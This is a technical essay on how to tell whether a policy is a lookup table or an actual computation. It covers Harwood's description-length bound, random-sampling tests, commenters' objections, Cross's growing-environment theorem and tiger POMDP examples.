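
Harwood's example is a one-million-bit program that seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. If all the tested inputs and outputs are different, every nᵢ is 1 and L = m log₂ m. L reaches one million bits at about 63,000 cells, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. The program may still do something else with untested strings.

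L is slightly above the minimum, even for tables of this kind. Because inputs and outputs alternate, the program can use a separate code for each column. This saves one bit per cell and raises the threshold in the example to about 33,300 inputs.

### The test for a policy

For a policy, the inputs are histories and the outputs are actions. A table of n histories has 2n cells. Each history appears once, so its codeword takes log₂ n + 1 bits. The actions take 1 + e bits on average, where e is again their empirical entropy. The total is

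L = n(log₂ n + 2 + e)

A table in fixed order doesn't store the histories, so it takes only about ne bits.

The difference is large because a policy has many histories and few actions. For the ten-step tiger rule with a lead of two, L is 13,198 bits, while the compressed list of actions takes 923. Suppose a program for this rule takes 1,104 + 16H bits, as the filter does with its cutoffs and a 1,000-bit decoder. Harwood's formula rules out a table from H = 7, when the 127 histories would need 1,248 bits and the program takes 1,216. But a table in fixed order is still shorter than the program until H = 11, when its 2,047 entries take 1,925 bits. To show that a program isn't a table, we have to compare it with the shortest kind of table, so the relevant threshold is H = 11.

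If the tester tries only some of the histories, the table's length also depends on what it does with the others. A table that has to recognise histories it doesn't contain needs at least

log₂ C(U, n) + n log₂|A|

bits for n out of U possible histories, according to *Nearly Optimal Static Las Vegas Succinct Dictionary* (2019). The first term records which histories the table contains. A static function can return any action for the missing histories, so it needs only the second term. With two observations, three equally common actions and H = 20, the lengths are:

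| Kind of table | 1,000 of the histories | All 1,048,575 histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harwood's formula | 13,551 bits | 24.7 million bits |
| Recognises missing histories | 13,055 bits | 1.66 million bits |
| Returns any action for missing histories | 1,585 bits | 1.66 million bits |

A table of 1,585 bits can therefore pass a test of 1,000 histories if its designer knew in advance which histories the tester would choose. The tester would have to check about 631,000 histories to rule out such a table in a million-bit program.

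Far fewer are enough if the tester draws them at random after the program is finished. Shieber uses this kind of sampling to argue that a Turing test can reveal a general ability. If a machine can answer at most half of all questions well, the probability that it answers more than three quarters of k random questions well is below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for k = 100.

Suppose that a million-bit program gives the right action after each of 1,000 random histories from the 20-step problem. If it were wrong on more than 1% of all histories, this would happen with probability less than 1 in 23,000. We can therefore be fairly confident that it is right on at least 99% of them. For most policies with three equally common actions, any table that accurate takes at least about 1.57 million bits, so the program is too short to be one.

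### Objections and replies

Commenters on Harwood's post asked how to distinguish compression from computation. One noted that the bound seems to let a table use any decompression program, and described a program that can recognise a correct output but not calculate it, so it tries every possible output in turn. Harwood replied that even a compressed table has a row for each input and output that one can point to. Harwood also argued that a program cannot check whether y = f(x) without first calculating f(x). This is wrong, since a program can check a square root by squaring it. But the program that tries every output has no rows, so by Harwood's definition it is still not a table.

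A table is harder to classify when its decompression program does most of the computation. In the example with the thousand zeros, an obvious way to compress the outputs is to leave out the zeros and add them back when reading. The table's two columns are then identical, and the decompression program alone computes the function. The learned static functions of Hermann and colleagues are an intermediate case because they combine a predictive model with stored corrections. On synthetic data, they take up to about 1,000 times less space than earlier designs. Length alone can't show which of these programs are tables, because the shortest program for a written-out table is almost as short as the shortest program for the policy. A bound of this kind therefore holds only for a stated family of codes, such as those that use only the frequencies of the actions.

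Another commenter asked about a table that first applies a hash function, which maps many inputs to a smaller set of indexes, so that a few rows can answer a huge number of inputs. The commenter suggested that the number of distinct outputs would give a more robust lower limit on the table's size, and Harwood agreed. This limit is almost useless for policies. In the tiger problem, which has only three actions, it rules out only tables with fewer than three rows.

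Harwood distinguishes between preprocessing that merges inputs and preprocessing that only relabels them. For example, a program for f(x) = (x mod 10)² can calculate x mod 10 and then look up the square in a ten-row table. Harwood counts this as computing the function because the first step merges inputs that have the same remainder, and therefore the same output.

By this criterion, a history table in fixed order is still a table, since different histories have different indexes. A Bayes filter followed by a list of actions, one for each reachable belief, is usually not a table, because the filter merges histories. For the restless tiger, however, the filter merges no histories while the agent listens, so the combination is still a table. The same filter with a cutoff for each step has no such list, so it is not a table.

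A third objection was that the distinction doesn't matter if two programs behave identically. One commenter wrote that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table. The commenter also thought the choice of algorithm almost always matters more than whether the program is a table. Harwood accepted that there is little difference if the table covers every possible input. But in most interesting cases there are more possible inputs than a table could hold, so a finite table must eventually give a different answer. Knowing a program's structure then helps to predict what it will do in untested situations.

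In a POMDP with a fixed horizon H, a full history table covers every input, so no test within that horizon can distinguish it from a filter. If the agent has to act for longer, the table has no entry for decision H + 1, while a filter with a fixed cutoff can continue.

### Growing environments instead of a length cap

Altair also suggests excluding tables by enlarging the set of environments until a table has no row for what it encounters. Winter Cross proves a result of this kind in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. The paper uses a sequence of environments, each containing the one before, and the set of goals grows with them. To choose an action, a policy reads a string that encodes the goal, the starting state and the history. Its performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of goal and starting state. The faster this sum grows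 along the sequence, the more robust the policy is.

A table here has finitely many entries and one default action for all other inputs, so its entries can include only finitely many pairs of goal and starting state. Every input in a run contains that run's pair, so if the pair is not in the table, the policy takes the default action at every step. The table's performance is therefore at most a constant plus the performance of always taking the default action. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy that repeats a single action, it cannot be a table of any size.

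Cross then assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, which reads the string one symbol at a time and outputs an action determined by its final state. If the policy isn't a table, at least two actions must each result from infinitely many strings, because otherwise the policy would consist of one default action and a finite list of exceptions. For each of these two actions, some of the strings are longer than the automaton's number of states, so the automaton must revisit a state while reading them. Each action therefore has a loop on the way to a state that outputs it. Cross concludes that a sufficiently robust policy has at least two distinct classifying loops.

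The two loops may consist of the same states. For example, an automaton that outputs one action after an even number of symbols and another after an odd number needs only one loop through two states. Cross's count is correct for this automaton only if that loop is counted once for each action.

A growing environment makes the length cap unnecessary, because a table with a trillion rows fails for the same reason as a table with ten. But the result requires growth without limit and does not apply to any single finite environment, where a large enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best performance. The first part of the argument also works for a POMDP with a growing horizon. A tiger table that covers ten decisions and then only listens loses one point per step after the tenth, while the rule with a lead of two still gains about 1.08 points per step.

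### What remains when tables are excluded

A program that isn't a history table doesn't necessarily contain a Bayes filter. For the optimal 20-step tiger policy, any cap on program length between 424 bits and 1.66 million bits excludes the history table but admits the Bayes filter with its cutoffs, the model for a planner, and the counter with a threshold for each step. These lengths don't include the decoder.

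Lowering the cap doesn't help in this problem. Altair expects the remaining policies to have more agent-like structure as n falls, but a cap of 120 bits would exclude both the filter and the planner's 134-bit model while leaving the 100-bit counter, which contains no probabilities. Altair requires the cap to admit an ideal agent, which rules out a cap that low, but any cap that admits the filter or the planner also admits the counter.

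Other short policies don't keep track of the hidden state. In mazes without loops, an agent that always follows the left wall reaches the exit, which is Altair's example of why the environments have to be diverse. Fixed plans and short window tables can also perform well in some problems. Cross's theorem doesn't exclude window tables either. One of Cross's examples is an automaton with two loops that chooses its action by the last symbol alone.

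More varied environments rule out some of these policies. With a sensor accuracy of 60%, for example, the tiger agent needs a lead of six growls instead of two to be 90% sure, so a fixed counter would do badly in a set of tiger problems with very different sensors. A program that stores a separate threshold for each sensor could still do well without a Bayes filter, as long as it can tell which sensor it has.

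*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents need belief-like memory from a different premise: low average regret on bets about future observations. If two histories call for opposite bets with high confidence and the agent's memory is the same after both, the agent must often bet wrongly after at least one of them. Low regret therefore requires memory that distinguishes such histories. A full history table also meets this requirement because it never merges two histories, so ruling it out still requires a limit on program length or a growing environment.
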